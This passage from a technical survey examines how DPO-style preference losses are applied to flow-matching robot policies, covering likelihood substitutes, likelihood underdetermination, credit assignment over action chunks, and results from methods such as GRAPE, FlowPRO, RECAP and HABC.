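A policy usually has a low error on chunks that it is likely to produce. The loss then uses

D = β[ℓ_ref(a⁺) − ℓ_π(a⁺)] − β[ℓ_ref(a⁻) − ℓ_π(a⁻)]

apart from a constant factor that varies between papers. Training lowers the policy's error on the preferred chunk and raises it on the rejected one.

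In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived Flow-DPO, a flow version of DPO in which β shrinks as the input gets noisier. On video generators, the shrinking β produced visual artefacts and *reward hacking*, meaning higher scores without better videos. A constant β was more stable and gave better results, although it doesn't follow from the derivation.

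β is also hard to carry over from one model to another. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives 2,500 as a typical effective value for image models. At that value, an advantage of 0.002 in squared error makes D equal to 5 and reduces the push to 0.7% of its maximum. The paper reports that earlier methods needed learning rates as low as 10⁻⁸ and limits on the gradient to remain stable. Its loss replaces the logistic weight with a linear one that never falls below a small positive value, so separated pairs keep contributing. Generating an image from a prompt is a one-step task, so saturation doesn't require a long sequence of actions.

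### CrossVLA

*CrossVLA* (Liu, 2026) applied this substitute to π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a large pretrained model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. The estimator averages the squared error at four fixed values of t, from 0.125 to 0.875, with a small random shift. The training data were about 200 pairs of chunks for each of four groups of simulated tasks in the LIBERO benchmark. These chunks came from the model's own attempts, with varying amounts of noise added to the actions. Training took 500 steps, with β at 0.1.

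| Success rate (%) | Published π0.5 | π0.5 in Liu's own test | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Object | 98.2 | 98 | 98 |
| Goal | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Long-horizon | 92.4 | 94 | 94 |
| Average | 96.85 | 98 | 98 |

Liu reports an average gain of 1.15 percentage points, but that gain is relative to published figures. In Liu's own test, the untrained model had the same success rates as the trained one. Each rate comes from 50 attempts with one random seed, so one attempt changes a rate by 2 points. The experiment shows that this training can leave a nearly perfect policy intact, but it doesn't support Liu's conclusion that the substitute is a calibrated preference signal.

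Liu also trained OpenVLA, which outputs actions as tokens, so their probabilities can be computed exactly. Its average success rate rose from 62.75% to 73.2% after DPO training. This is better evidence that DPO can help a robot policy, but OpenVLA had far more room to improve, and its starting rate was well below the published average of 76.5%. Liu attributes that shortfall to the default settings for choosing tokens.

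### How far the substitute is from the likelihood

*DEFLECT* (2026), which also trains a flow-matching robot policy with DPO, states that the substitute is not the exact log-likelihood and that the gap between them changes with the network's parameters. If each model's substitute score is its log-likelihood minus a gap g, then

substitute D = true D − β[change in g for a⁺ − change in g for a⁻]

where each change is the policy's gap minus the reference's. The error is zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical. After that, it stays at zero only if the gaps for both chunks change equally.

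*When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?* (Han, Sun and Lin, 2026) gives an example in which this kind of substitute fails completely. A swirl added to the network's predictions rotates points around the centre of a round, two-dimensional distribution. The distribution doesn't change, so every true log-ratio is 0. But the prediction error at the centre rises, and with the paper's weighting, a swirl of strength 3 gives a log-ratio of about −3, as if the central point had become 20 times less likely.

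They also derive an exact formula for the error. If a model has fully learned a fixed dataset, a weight that increases towards the finished action removes the main part of the error. In 32 dimensions, this reduced the average error in the log-likelihood from 19.4 to 3.0. The same improvement is not guaranteed for a model still being trained on preferences or rewards. In reward-based training on artificial distributions, the average log-ratio error was 7.9 in one dimension and about 1,383 in 32, yet the average rewards were 0.995 and 0.910 respectively. A very inaccurate ratio can evidently still improve a policy. Updating the reference model helped, and no run with a fixed reference reached their target reward of 0.90. Standard DPO also keeps its reference fixed, but this result may not carry over to a loss on pairs.

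*DiPOD* (Jiang, Jiao et al., 2026) explains how training can widen the gap. When the algorithm tries to discourage an action, it can lower the substitute score either by making the action less likely or by widening the gap. The update may therefore damage the model's predictions without discouraging the action. In a two-token model small enough for exact calculation, the gap grew substantially during ordinary training, but was controlled by adding a term that keeps prediction error low on the model's own outputs. With one algorithm, adding this term raised a language model's score on number puzzles from 12.5% to 75.4%. In continuous control, a single initial round of training to reduce this error improved the rewards of a simulated humanoid imitating a dance and a run. All these experiments used rewards, but DPO also lowers the score of rejected actions, so it could widen the gap in the same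 way.

### When both actions become less likely

An exact likelihood would leave another problem. Suppose a Gaussian policy grips the peg, on average, 0.5 cm to the right of its centre, with a fixed standard deviation of 0.5 cm. A judge prefers a grip at the centre to a grip 1 cm to the right. If μ is the policy's average position in centimetres, the gap in log-density is

log π(central grip) − log π(off-centre grip) = 4(0.5 − μ)

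This gap keeps growing at the same rate after the policy has reached the central grip. It grows from 2 at μ = 0 to 10 at μ = −2, and with β at 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.60 to 0.31. But at μ = −2, the arm grips 2 cm to the left, where nobody has judged a grip, and the central grip is about 1,800 times less likely than before training. The loss keeps falling as the policy moves left, as if the comparison had shown that grips further left were better still. A comparison between the central grip and an off-centre grip on the left would push the policy back.

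As in the plain CPL loss, only the difference between the two log-likelihoods matters, so both can fall while unseen actions become more likely. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this *likelihood underdetermination* in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) measured a fall in the average log-likelihood of both preferred and rejected replies in language models. In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in an image generator, where the prediction errors on both preferred and rejected images rose while the difference between them moved in the intended direction. Their remedy weakens the push away from the rejected image whenever that push would also raise the error on the preferred one.

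Guo and colleagues trace the problem to a missing part of the loss. If one could average over all possible replies, the DPO loss would split into two terms:

- The first raises the log-likelihood of replies that win more than half their comparisons and lowers that of replies that win less than half.
- The second takes pairs of replies, whether or not anyone has judged them, and penalises differences between their implicit rewards.

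With a finite dataset, ordinary DPO computes the second term only for judged pairs, so it doesn't limit how much probability moves to unseen replies. Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) restores the full term with little extra computation by treating all unseen replies as one combined reply, whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the judged replies.

Suppose a policy can choose among a central grip, an off-centre grip and everything else, with reference probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A policy with probabilities of 0.52, 0.07 and 0.41 has the same DPO loss as one with probabilities of 0.052, 0.007 and 0.941. With β at 1, PRO's penalty for the difference between the central grip and everything else is 0.03 for the first policy and 0.68 for the second, so the first has the lower PRO loss.

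As DPO training continued on a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, replies grew sharply longer and win rates fell, while both stayed steady with PRO. Another model scored 29.0% on an instruction-following test with PRO, compared with 19.2% with DPO.

Continuous actions weaken the idea of a combined reply. Two exact actions have a total probability of zero, so "everything else" always has a probability of 1 and an implicit reward of 0. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, therefore penalise each judged action's own implicit reward r for moving away from 0:

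penalty = −½[log σ(r) + log σ(−r)]

Here σ is the logistic function. The penalty limits how far the likelihoods of both actions can fall together, but it also resists making the preferred action more likely. Wu and colleagues add an imitation term for preferred actions, and their full method had the highest success rate of those they compared on four two-armed robot tasks. They still compute r from the flow-matching error as a substitute for the likelihood, so the penalty limits changes in the likelihood only indirectly.

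### One step or many

The table separates what would remain in a one-step task from what a longer sequence adds.

| Difficulty | With one step | As the sequence grows |
|---|---|---|
| Densities depend on units and width | present | constants that don't cancel grow in proportion to length |
| Saturation | possible if β is large | D grows in proportion to length for the same shift per step |
| Variance of probability ratios | modest if the policies are similar | can grow exponentially |
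| Error in substitute likelihoods | present | errors add up across chunks |
| Likelihood underdetermination | present | unseen actions can lead to states without data |
| Temporal credit assignment | absent | one judgment covers more actions |

For example, a 500-step attempt contains 50 chunks of ten actions. If the substitute overestimates each chunk's log-ratio by 0.1, the total is too high by 5. If the errors are instead independent with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the typical total error is about 0.7.

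A cheap, exact likelihood would remove only the substitute's error.

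## Whole trajectories or paired actions in large robot policies

Despite these difficulties, several teams have trained large robot policies with DPO-style losses and raised their success rates. Some apply one preference to a whole attempt, as a chatbot developer would to a whole reply. Others collect comparisons between two actions in the same state, so the loss doesn't have to spread one preference over a long sequence.

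### GRAPE and whole attempts

An early success came from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*. They fine-tuned OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters. Their loss applies the DPO derivation to a whole trajectory τ instead of a reply. Both attempts must start from the same state with the same instruction, so that the normalising terms cancel. The transition probabilities also cancel, which leaves a sum over the steps:

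log[π(τ) / π_ref(τ)] = log[π(a₁ | s₁) / π_ref(a₁ | s₁)] + … + log[π(a_T | s_T) / π_ref(a_T | s_T)]

Every action in an attempt therefore gets the same training signal. When the attempts being compared are complete and start from the same state, luck is the main thing that can still distort the comparison on a real robot.

A program ranked the attempts, so nobody had to compare videos. The policy made five attempts at each task, and the program paired the attempt that scored highest with the one that scored lowest. To compute the scores, a vision-language model first divides the task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it to a plate and placing it there. Other models find key points in the images, and GPT-4o writes a cost function for each stage, for instance to penalise collisions or long paths. The score is

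score = 0.01 · log π(τ) + 0.01 · e^(−C₁) · e^(−C₂) · … + 2 · success

where Cᵢ is the cost of stage i, and success is 1 or 0. The first term favours attempts that are probable under the current policy.

Zhang and colleagues multiply the stage terms because early mistakes affect later stages. However, the product equals e^(−(C₁ + C₂ + …)), which depends only on the total cost, so a high cost in an early stage counts no more than the same cost in a late one. The stage costs also affect only the ranking of attempts. Even if the program has found that the grasp went wrong, the loss uses only which attempt was better and weights all the actions in that attempt equally.

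On a real arm, with ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, GRAPE succeeded 50.3% of the time, compared with 32.3% for the same model after imitation learning alone. The headline gains, 51.79% on familiar tasks and 58.20% on new ones, are relative increases. The preference data for the real robot came from 15 tasks and contained only 30 attempts, which makes 15 paired comparisons, or at most 15 bits. A gain of 18 points from so few comparisons suggests that a pretrained policy may need only a small correction. Part of the gain may also come from making the policy's own successes more likely. The baselines don't include a policy trained to imitate only the preferred attempts, which would have separated these explanations.

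The choice of pairs affected the average success rate in simulation, which was 43.1% with pairs chosen by the full score and 34.6% when a random success was paired with a random failure. Leaving out the stage costs gave 36.8%. That drop is hard to reconcile with the published weights, because success adds 2 to the score, while the stage term can add at most 0.01 unless some costs are negative. The costs did change the real robot's behaviour, since its collision rate was 29.8% when the team put more emphasis on collisions, compared with 53.3% after imitation learning.

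Zhang and colleagues also trained OpenVLA with DPO on preferences between single steps, and this version reached 39.3% on the real arm. They conclude that comparing whole attempts avoids low-level noise. This result depends heavily on how reliable the step-level preferences were.

### PREFINE and inherited labels

Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026), in *PREFINE*, also start from labels on whole trajectories, but they apply the loss to one state at a time. They aim to make an existing policy safer without new attempts. The policy already earns high rewards but incurs safety costs, for instance by moving too fast. For each task, they select 100 safe, high-reward trajectories and 20 unsafe ones. A trajectory counts as safe if its total cost stays below a threshold.

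The safe and unsafe trajectories rarely pass through exactly the same states, so PREFINE creates the missing half of each comparison. In a state from a safe trajectory, the recorded action counts as the better one, and an action sampled from the current policy counts as the worse one. In a state from an unsafe trajectory, the recorded action counts as worse and the sampled one as better. Both actions start from the same state, so its value cancels. For states from safe trajectories, the loss also includes an imitation term:

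loss = −log σ(D) − λ log π(a⁺ | s)

Here σ is the logistic function, D is the usual DPO difference for the two actions, and λ sets the weight of imitation.

This solves the problem of different starting states but not the credit problem. Each recorded action inherits the label of its whole trajectory, and nobody checks whether the sampled action is better or worse. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are noisy. They found that about 70% of the comparisons on HalfCheetah had contradictory cost labels early in training, and 62% did at the end. On Walker2d, the share fell from 54% to 38%. They also tried taking the second action from the nearest recorded state where possible, but that made the labels worse, with 75% contradictory on HalfCheetah at the end and 60% on Walker2d.

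Training can still work if unsafe actions are more common in unsafe trajectories, because the errors partly average out. Credit assignment is also easier in the five of the 12 tasks that limit a robot's speed, because a speed violation soon follows the actions that caused it. A task where a bad grip causes a jam a hundred steps later would be a harder test.

PREFINE cut the average normalised cost over the 12 tasks from 5.65 to 0.36, where anything below 1 counts as safe. Only one task stayed above the limit. The average normalised reward fell from 0.87 to 0.65. The four-legged Ant's reward stayed at 0.93, but Hopper's fell from 0.93 to 0.66, and the reward on a task with a rolling ball fell from 0.95 to 0.41. Verma and colleagues describe the overall result as keeping expert-level performance, which is true of Ant but not of the other two tasks. Imitating the safe trajectories alone gave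 an average reward of 0.57 and a cost of 2.14, so training on comparisons improved both.

The imitation term was essential because without it the reward dropped sharply within the first 10,000 training steps, even though the cost fell further. Verma and colleagues explain that the term also keeps the sampled actions reasonable. If the policy drifted far from its data, it would generate strange actions for its own comparisons.

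### Two actions from one state

PREFINE's comparisons have a useful form, even though the labels are unreliable. In a *same-state pair*, a better and a worse action, or action chunk, start from one and the same state. If a whole chunk counts as a single action, its implicit reward under the best policy is Q(s, a) − V(s). For two chunks from the same state, V(s) cancels and the difference is

D = Q(s, a⁺) − Q(s, a⁻)

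The pair of chunks can start at any point in an attempt, and neither chunk has to run to the end of the task. Luck in a single attempt doesn't distort the comparison, because Q is an average over outcomes. In the peg example, the chance of success is 0.8 after a central grip and 0.2 after an off-centre one, so D should be 0.6 before the KL penalty, however smooth or wobbly the later carry is. Training on this pair therefore changes the grip and assigns no credit to the wobble.

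However, the label has to reflect everything that follows the chunk. Someone comparing two grips must know which one is more likely to lead to an insertion. Same-state pairs therefore turn the problem of dividing credit into a problem of getting good labels. The actions within a chunk also still share one label.

### Rolling the robot back

In FlowPRO, released in June 2026, Wu and colleagues get these labels from a human operator. The operator watches the policy run and stops it when it is about to fail. The robot then moves back to a point the operator chooses, just before the error. A headset shows the camera image from that moment so the operator can put the objects back where they were. The operator then steers the robot through the correct movement. The robot's own path from the chosen point becomes the rejected trajectory, and the operator's demonstration becomes the preferred one.

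The two paths share only their first state, so a program has to create pairs for the later states. For a state on the failed path, the worse chunk is the robot's next 50 actions, which last one second. To make the better chunk, the program finds the closest point on the corrected path. The first 35 actions follow a smooth curve that joins the corrected path a little past that point, and the program copies the last 15 from the demonstration.

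States on the corrected path have no worse action to pair with the demonstrated chunk, so the program uses that chunk as both halves of the pair. The preference terms then cancel, leaving only the imitation term and the penalty on large changes in likelihood. The program applies the same loss to ordinary demonstrations in this way.

The team tested the method on a two-armed robot with two base models, π0.5 and its predecessor π0. The robot had to pack two cosmetics containers into a holder, cap a pen in mid-air, plug a USB lamp into a power strip held by its other arm, and pack a pen into a soft pencil case with a zip. Operators supplied 90 to 161 corrections per task over three rounds. The table gives success rates in percent, each averaged over three training runs with 100 trials per run.

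| Task | π0, trajectory loss | π0, FlowPRO | π0.5, trajectory loss | π0.5, FlowPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics containers | 92 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Pen cap | 94 | 98 | 93 | 99 |
| USB lamp | 87 | 92 | 91 | 95 |
| Pencil case | 88 | 93 | 90 | 93 |

Wu and colleagues report margins of 3 to 7 points, which average 4.75. FlowPRO cut the average failure rate by about half, from 8.75% to 4%.

The trajectory loss in this test is a modified version of GRAPE's. It sums the flow-matching substitute for the log-likelihood over each trajectory and uses the same corrections, imitation term and penalty as FlowPRO. This makes it a good test of whether finer comparisons help, although FlowPRO also trained on the synthetic chunks, and the trajectory version had to skip some states because whole trajectories took too much memory.

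Both versions benefited from the rollback, because the operator had already narrowed each comparison to the stretch around the error. The margin of 3 to 7 points therefore measures how much finer comparisons add after a person has located the error. Locating the error may help much more. The corrections were also valuable without the rejected actions. Imitating only the corrections, with the same mix of old and new data, averaged 89.3% success, compared with 91.3% for the trajectory loss and 96.0% for FlowPRO. A variant of π*0.6, which gives the policy a better-or-worse label as an extra input, averaged 91.5%.

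### Good credit does not rescue plain DPO

Wu and colleagues also tested the loss with parts removed, using only the cosmetics task and one round of corrections. They ran each version in 100 trials from familiar starting positions and 100 with objects in areas the robot had never seen in its original training.

| Loss | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| FlowPRO | 94% | 91% |
| FlowPRO without imitation | 88% | 81% |
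| Imitation only | 90% | 75% |
| DPO with imitation | 87% | 70% |
| Plain DPO | 13% | 5% |

Plain DPO failed almost completely even though each pair compared actions in the same state. Its implicit reward for the preferred actions fell to around −100 but stayed higher than its reward for the rejected actions. Better credit assignment can't prevent this problem, which is called likelihood underdetermination.

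Adding imitation to DPO kept the preferred actions likely, but the implicit reward of the rejected ones kept falling without limit, and the result was slightly worse than imitation alone. Rejected actions helped only when the loss also contained the penalty on large changes. With that penalty, using them added 4 points in familiar positions and 16 in new ones. These gains are the study's strongest evidence that learning from mistakes improves on copying the corrections, although they come from one task.

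### When the error began

FlowPRO relies on the operator to decide how far to roll back. If a peg jams because of an off-centre grip, the operator may move the arm back only to the rim of the hole. The demonstration then teaches the robot to cope with a crooked peg, but the bad grip is not penalized. Rolling back to before the grip includes both the grip and the smooth carry that followed it.

The synthetic chunks can add another error in the second case. The program finds the closest point on the corrected path by comparing each gripper's position, orientation and how far it is open, but not the position of the peg within the gripper. Halfway through the carry, the arm may therefore be close to the corrected path while still holding the peg off-centre. The "better" chunk then copies a movement that worked only because the demonstrator had gripped the peg well. This matters less if the robot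 learns to correct the grip, since it would then rarely reach such states.

*Human-Assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) instead labels actions by a fixed rule. When the policy gets into trouble, a person takes over and finishes the task. The program then marks the last ten actions before the takeover as undesirable and all the others, including the person's, as desirable. An earlier version of the paper, *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (2025), describes the method and experiments in detail.

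The labels don't come in pairs, because a robot often can't undo what it has done and try a second action from the same state. If r is the log-ratio of an action's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, training maximises

λ_D · σ(r − z₀) for a desirable action

λ_U · σ(z₀ − r) for an undesirable action

Here z₀ is an estimate of the average KL divergence between the two policies. The weight λ_D on a desirable action is larger when the policy's predicted action is far from the recorded action, and the weight λ_U on an undesirable action is larger when the two are close.

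On four simulated tasks, the average success rate was 48%, compared with 40.5% for the original policy, 41.5% for a trajectory-level loss and 43.5% for a version with unweighted labels. On a real robot that had to fit a square block over a stick, the success rate was 85%, compared with 65% for the original policy and 75% for the trajectory-level loss. Each real-robot figure comes from only 20 trials.

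The rule works if mistakes become visible quickly. The real robot acted 20 times a second, so the ten-action window covers half a second. If an off-centre grip caused a jam a hundred steps later, the rule would penalize the end of the carry and mark the grip as desirable. Even within the window, some actions may be correct. Xia and colleagues exempt the gripper command from the penalty because a robot may be right to keep its gripper closed just before a failure.

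*PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi et al., 2026) avoids having to determine when the error occurred by comparing what a person does during a takeover with what the policy would have done from the same state. At each moment of the takeover, the person's next ten actions are treated as the better chunk, and the policy generates the worse one, which the robot never executes. These comparisons train a preference model, whose gradient then steers the actions of a frozen π0.5 policy.

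On four precise insertion tasks, with 50 trials each, this raised the average success rate from 69% to 90.5%. Fine-tuning the policy to imitate the same takeovers gave 84.5%. Because all the pairs come from states after the person has stepped in, they mostly teach recovery, such as how to move a badly aligned plug into its socket. They may contain nothing about the earlier movement that misaligned the plug. The human chunk also isn't a fixed plan, since the person reacts to what happens while carrying it out.

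### Ranking actions without an operator

In *NORA-1.5*, Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025) create same-state pairs without waiting for a failure. Their policy generates several chunks of five actions for one camera image, and a *world model* predicts what the camera would show after each chunk. A chunk scores well if the prediction is close to a goal image and its actions are close to those in a recorded demonstration. The higher-scoring chunk in each pair is the preferred one, and DPO trains the policy on these pairs.

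This assumes that a program can judge five actions in isolation. The result depends on the goal it uses. On one set of simulated tasks, ranking only by distance to the final goal lowered the success rate from 77.9% to 76.4%. Hung and colleagues suspect that the model predicts distant outcomes poorly. Five actions also barely change how close the task is to completion. The success rate was 78.7% when the goal was the image five steps later in the demonstration, and 81.2% when the program ranked only by distance to the demonstrated actions.

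The best combination in simulation was the final goal plus the demonstrated actions, at 82.8%. On a real arm, that combination reached only 61.5%. The nearer goal plus the demonstrated actions worked best there, raising the success rate from 56.9% to 70.0% over 13 tasks with ten trials each. On LIBERO, where the policy already succeeded 94.5% of the time, the best ranking added half a percentage point.

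When comparisons rely on demonstrations, a good alternative movement gets a low score if it differs from the recorded one. The states also come from successful recordings, so the comparisons provide little information about how to recover from a mistake.

The loss in NORA-1.5 has neither an imitation term nor FlowPRO's penalty, yet the policy did not collapse. This may be because both chunks in a pair come from the policy itself and are therefore similar. In FlowPRO, the better chunk comes from a person or a computed curve and may be far from anything the policy would do.

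### Why PAWS and FlowPRO seem to disagree

PAWS worked better when all the steps in a segment shared one weight, while FlowPRO worked better when each chunk had its own comparison. These results are compatible because the finer signals came from different sources. PAWS had to infer every per-step score from judgments of 64-step segments, so the summed scores were more reliable than the individual ones. FlowPRO instead gets new information from the operator, who chooses where to roll back and shows what the robot should have done.

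The two methods also work at a similar scale, since a chunk in FlowPRO contains 50 actions, nearly as many as a segment in PAWS. They differ in that FlowPRO compares two chunks from the same state, whereas PAWS learns from segments that may start anywhere.

Other results fit this explanation. In GRAPE's experiments, DPO on single steps did worse than the trajectory-level loss. Xia and colleagues also tested DPO on same-state pairs, but made the worse actions by adding random noise to the policy's predictions. The average success rate fell from the original policy's 40.5% to 37%. They attribute the drop to the lack of real mistakes in the data. Comparing actions from the same state therefore helps only if the worse action resembles a mistake the robot would actually make and the label is right. None of these studies tested the explanation directly, for instance by training FlowPRO on chunk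 labels inferred from its own trajectory labels.

### The cost of paired actions

Someone has to watch the robot throughout each attempt, react before it fails, and be able to perform the task through the robot. The corrections can be short. Tang and colleagues used 50 attempts per task with about 2 to 5 seconds of human control in each, or roughly 2 to 4 minutes per task. Rating video clips requires much less skill, and people can do it later and elsewhere.

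FlowPRO also needs a reset after every rollback. In Wu and colleagues' survey of their operators, about 56% agreed that resetting was quick and easy, while roughly 80% or more gave favourable answers to each of the other four questions. A reset by eye is only approximate, and a soft pencil case may not return to its earlier shape. The two paths then start from slightly different states, and the values of those states cancel only if the difference doesn't affect the chance of success.

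Some actions, such as spilling a liquid or breaking a part, can't be reversed. Action Preference Optimization can still use these failures, but without the advantage of comparing actions from the same state. The value z₀ is an average and doesn't show how difficult a particular state is. If the robot takes the best available actions with a badly held peg and a person takes over, its last ten actions still count as mistakes.

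Synthetic actions avoid some of this work but may be impossible or wrong. For example, a computed curve could pass through the wall of a socket. Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the curves short, usually a few millimetres to a centimetre, and by leaving out starting points in the last second before the operator intervened. They could not trace any failed trial to a synthetic movement. This is some evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that each synthetic chunk was better than the one it replaced. A simulator could compare the two by running both from the same state, but a real robot would need a reset for every pair.

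## Value estimates, stages and subgoals

FlowPRO depends on an operator who can tell when an error began. A learned value function can partly replace that judgment, because its estimate falls when an attempt starts to go wrong. Dividing a task into stages or subgoals also makes credit assignment easier, since each judgment then covers fewer actions. Most methods that take either approach don't use a preference loss, but OVOGO uses one for training its value estimates and DIPPER uses one for choosing subgoals.

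### Advantages from success labels

_π*0.6_ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trains a large robot policy on the policy's own attempts. The method, RECAP, needs only a human label of success or failure for each attempt. Every step subtracts 1 point, and a failed attempt subtracts a large number of points at the end. The value of a state is therefore minus the expected number of steps to success, lowered further by the risk of failure. A network learns this value by the Monte Carlo method, from what happened after each recorded moment.

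The advantage of an action compares the value now with the value 50 steps later:

A = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊₄₉ + V(sₜ₊₅₀) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the value is −300 just before the gripper closes on the peg. If the grip is central and the value rises to −230 over the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20. An off-centre grip often ends in failure, so the value might instead fall to −420, making the advantage −50 − 420 + 300 = −170. If a smooth carry then raises the value from −420 to −370 over the next 50 steps, its advantage is 0. The negative advantage is therefore assigned to the steps around the grip, even if the peg jams much later. The robot acts 50 times a second, so actions up to a second before the grip share that negative advantage, and only averaging over many attempts can separate their effect from that of the grip.

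RECAP then reduces each advantage to one bit. A threshold for each task marks roughly 40% of the actions in recent attempts as positive, and an operator's corrections always count as positive. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, but its input includes the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". When the robot works, the input says "positive". By Bayes' rule,

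π(a | s, positive) = π(a | s) · P(positive | s, a) / P(positive | s)

If central and off-centre grips are equally common, and 80% of the central ones but only 20% of the off-centre ones count as positive, the share of central grips rises from 50% among all grips to 80% among the positive ones.

No preference loss remains in RECAP. It also needs no likelihood ratios, because all the training is imitation.

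The robots folded laundry, made espresso on a commercial machine and assembled cardboard boxes. The time limits of 200 to 600 seconds allow 10,000 to 30,000 steps, far more than a person could judge as one segment. Training on the robots' own attempts and on corrections more than doubled the number of successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. A narrower test, of whether training could remove one particular mistake, is better evidence about credit assignment. Amin and colleagues laid out a shirt so that the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with success labels but no corrections or new demonstrations, the policy folded it properly 97% of the time.

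How a policy uses advantage estimates can evidently matter as much as having them, so the value function alone does not explain these results. On the T-shirts and shorts task, Amin and colleagues used the same data to train policies with PPO and with a form of imitation that weights each action based on its advantage. Both methods had far lower throughput than RECAP. PPO had to use a substitute for the likelihood and was stable only with small updates, while weighted imitation succeeded fairly often but produced slow policies.

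### When a person takes over

Human corrections create another credit assignment problem. If a robot grips a peg badly and a person steps in to insert it, the attempt is labeled a success, and a value function trained on that label learns that bad grips lead to success. If the attempt fails despite the person's help, the failure label lowers the estimated value of the correction.

Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) address this with HABC, a method presented in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*. If a person intervenes during an attempt, only the steps the policy takes after the last intervention get the outcome label, and the person's movements serve as demonstrations. If no one intervenes, the whole attempt gets the label.

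HABC estimates two values for each state. One is the probability p that the current policy will succeed, and the other, Vₑ, is minus the number of steps to success. The second estimate learns only from successful data, since a failed attempt has no number of steps to success. From one state s to the next state s′, the two advantages are

A_p = log[p′ / (1 − p′)] − log[p / (1 − p)]

Aₑ = −1 + Vₑ(s′) − Vₑ(s)

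and an action in a successful attempt gets the weight

w = 1 + tanh[(1 − p) · A_p + p · Aₑ]

The weight depends mostly on whether the action made success more likely when success is doubtful, and more on speed when success is nearly certain. If a central grip raises p from 0.5 to 0.8 in one step and Aₑ is 0, its weight is 1.6. An off-centre grip that cuts p to 0.2 has a weight of 0.4, even in an attempt that eventually succeeds. HABC then rescales the weights to an average of 1 and trains the policy by weighted imitation, without a preference loss. Failed attempts improve the estimate of p, but the policy doesn't imitate any of their actions, even a good grip.

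The tests used a two-armed robot and the π0.5 model, with 50 trials per result. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Task | Before online training | HABC, equal budget | HABC, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a pouch and zip it | 36 | 60 | 92 |
| Open a paper bag and insert a bottle | 44 | 78 | 88 |
| Put three items in a pouch and close it | 12 | 22 | 38 |

The middle column is the fairer measure of the method because all the methods there had the same training budget. HABC did best on every task. The last column reports the best policy found during further rounds of robot data collection, which the other methods did not get. Estimating speed separately shortened successful attempts by 32 to 162 frames.

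These results don't show how much the restricted labels contributed, because Fang and colleagues did not run HABC with the outcome label spread over the whole attempt. The closest comparison, a simplified version of RECAP that copies only actions above a threshold, differs from HABC in both the labels and the weighting. The rule also leaves the mistake before an intervention without a label, so the estimate of p has to be trained on such mistakes from attempts in which nobody intervened. Their data include some, because operators intervened in only about half of the failures.

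### A preference loss inside the critic

RECAP and HABC learn only from actions that a robot or a person has carried out. A policy could improve further if its value function, or *critic*, could also compare new actions, but choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to overestimate its value. Suppose five actions are all worth 0.5, and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will average about 0.62. If training uses that estimate as the target for an earlier state, the error spreads backwards through the task, and the policy learns to choose the actions that the critic overestimates most.

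*OVOGO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates learning returns from learning how nearby actions differ. Its critic learns returns only from recorded actions, whose consequences are known. It bootstraps from the values of actions in the data and uses a lower estimate where those values are uncertain. To rank nearby actions, the critic also trains on artificial comparisons. A program makes two altered copies of a recorded action chunk, one with a small disturbance and one with a disturbance twice as large in the same direction. In a successful attempt, the critic should rank the recorded chunk first, the slightly disturbed copy second and the strongly disturbed copy last. In a failed attempt, it only has to rank the recorded chunk above a random one.

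If g is the Q-value of the better chunk minus that of the worse one, the ranking loss is, apart from a constant,

loss = τ · log(1 + e^(−g/τ))

This is a Bradley-Terry loss on a same-state pair, with Q-values as the scores. The constant τ controls how soon the loss stops pushing the two scores apart. Returns in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, so a gap of 0.5 is large. At that gap, the push is 0.38 with τ = 1 but only 0.007 with τ = 0.1, the value used in the full method. The push stops completely when the gap reaches 1. Ordinary preference losses have no such limit, and here they could pull the Q-values away from the returns the robot earned.

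The comparisons rely on disturbances making actions worse. Yang and colleagues checked this by disturbing the original policy's actions on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of simulated two-armed tasks. Success fell from 60.7% to 56.1% with the smaller disturbance and to 49.4% with the larger one. Disturbances therefore make actions worse on average, but individual labels can be wrong. For example, if a disturbance happens to smooth out a wobble in a successful attempt, the original wobble still ranks above the smoother action.

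After training, the critic's parameters stay fixed. At each recorded observation, the current policy generates eight chunks, and the critic scores each one relative to the group's average. A chunk affects the policy only if all the critic's Q-estimates agree on whether it is above or below average. This stage updates the policy by policy gradient and uses no preference loss.

The table shows what each part of the critic added, as success rates in percent. LIBERO is the simulated benchmark used in the CrossVLA experiments.

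| Critic training | RoboTwin 2.0 | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| No further training of the policy | 60.7 | 71.4 |
| Returns only | 61.0 | 72.4 |
| Comparisons only | 55.9 | 53.3 |
| Both, τ = 1 and no limit on the gap | 63.2 | 71.1 |
| Both, full method | 68.2 | 78.4 |

Training on comparisons alone made the policy worse. Comparisons reward staying close to recorded actions but contain little information about an action's consequences. Training on returns alone barely helped, because the critic could not distinguish between similar actions.

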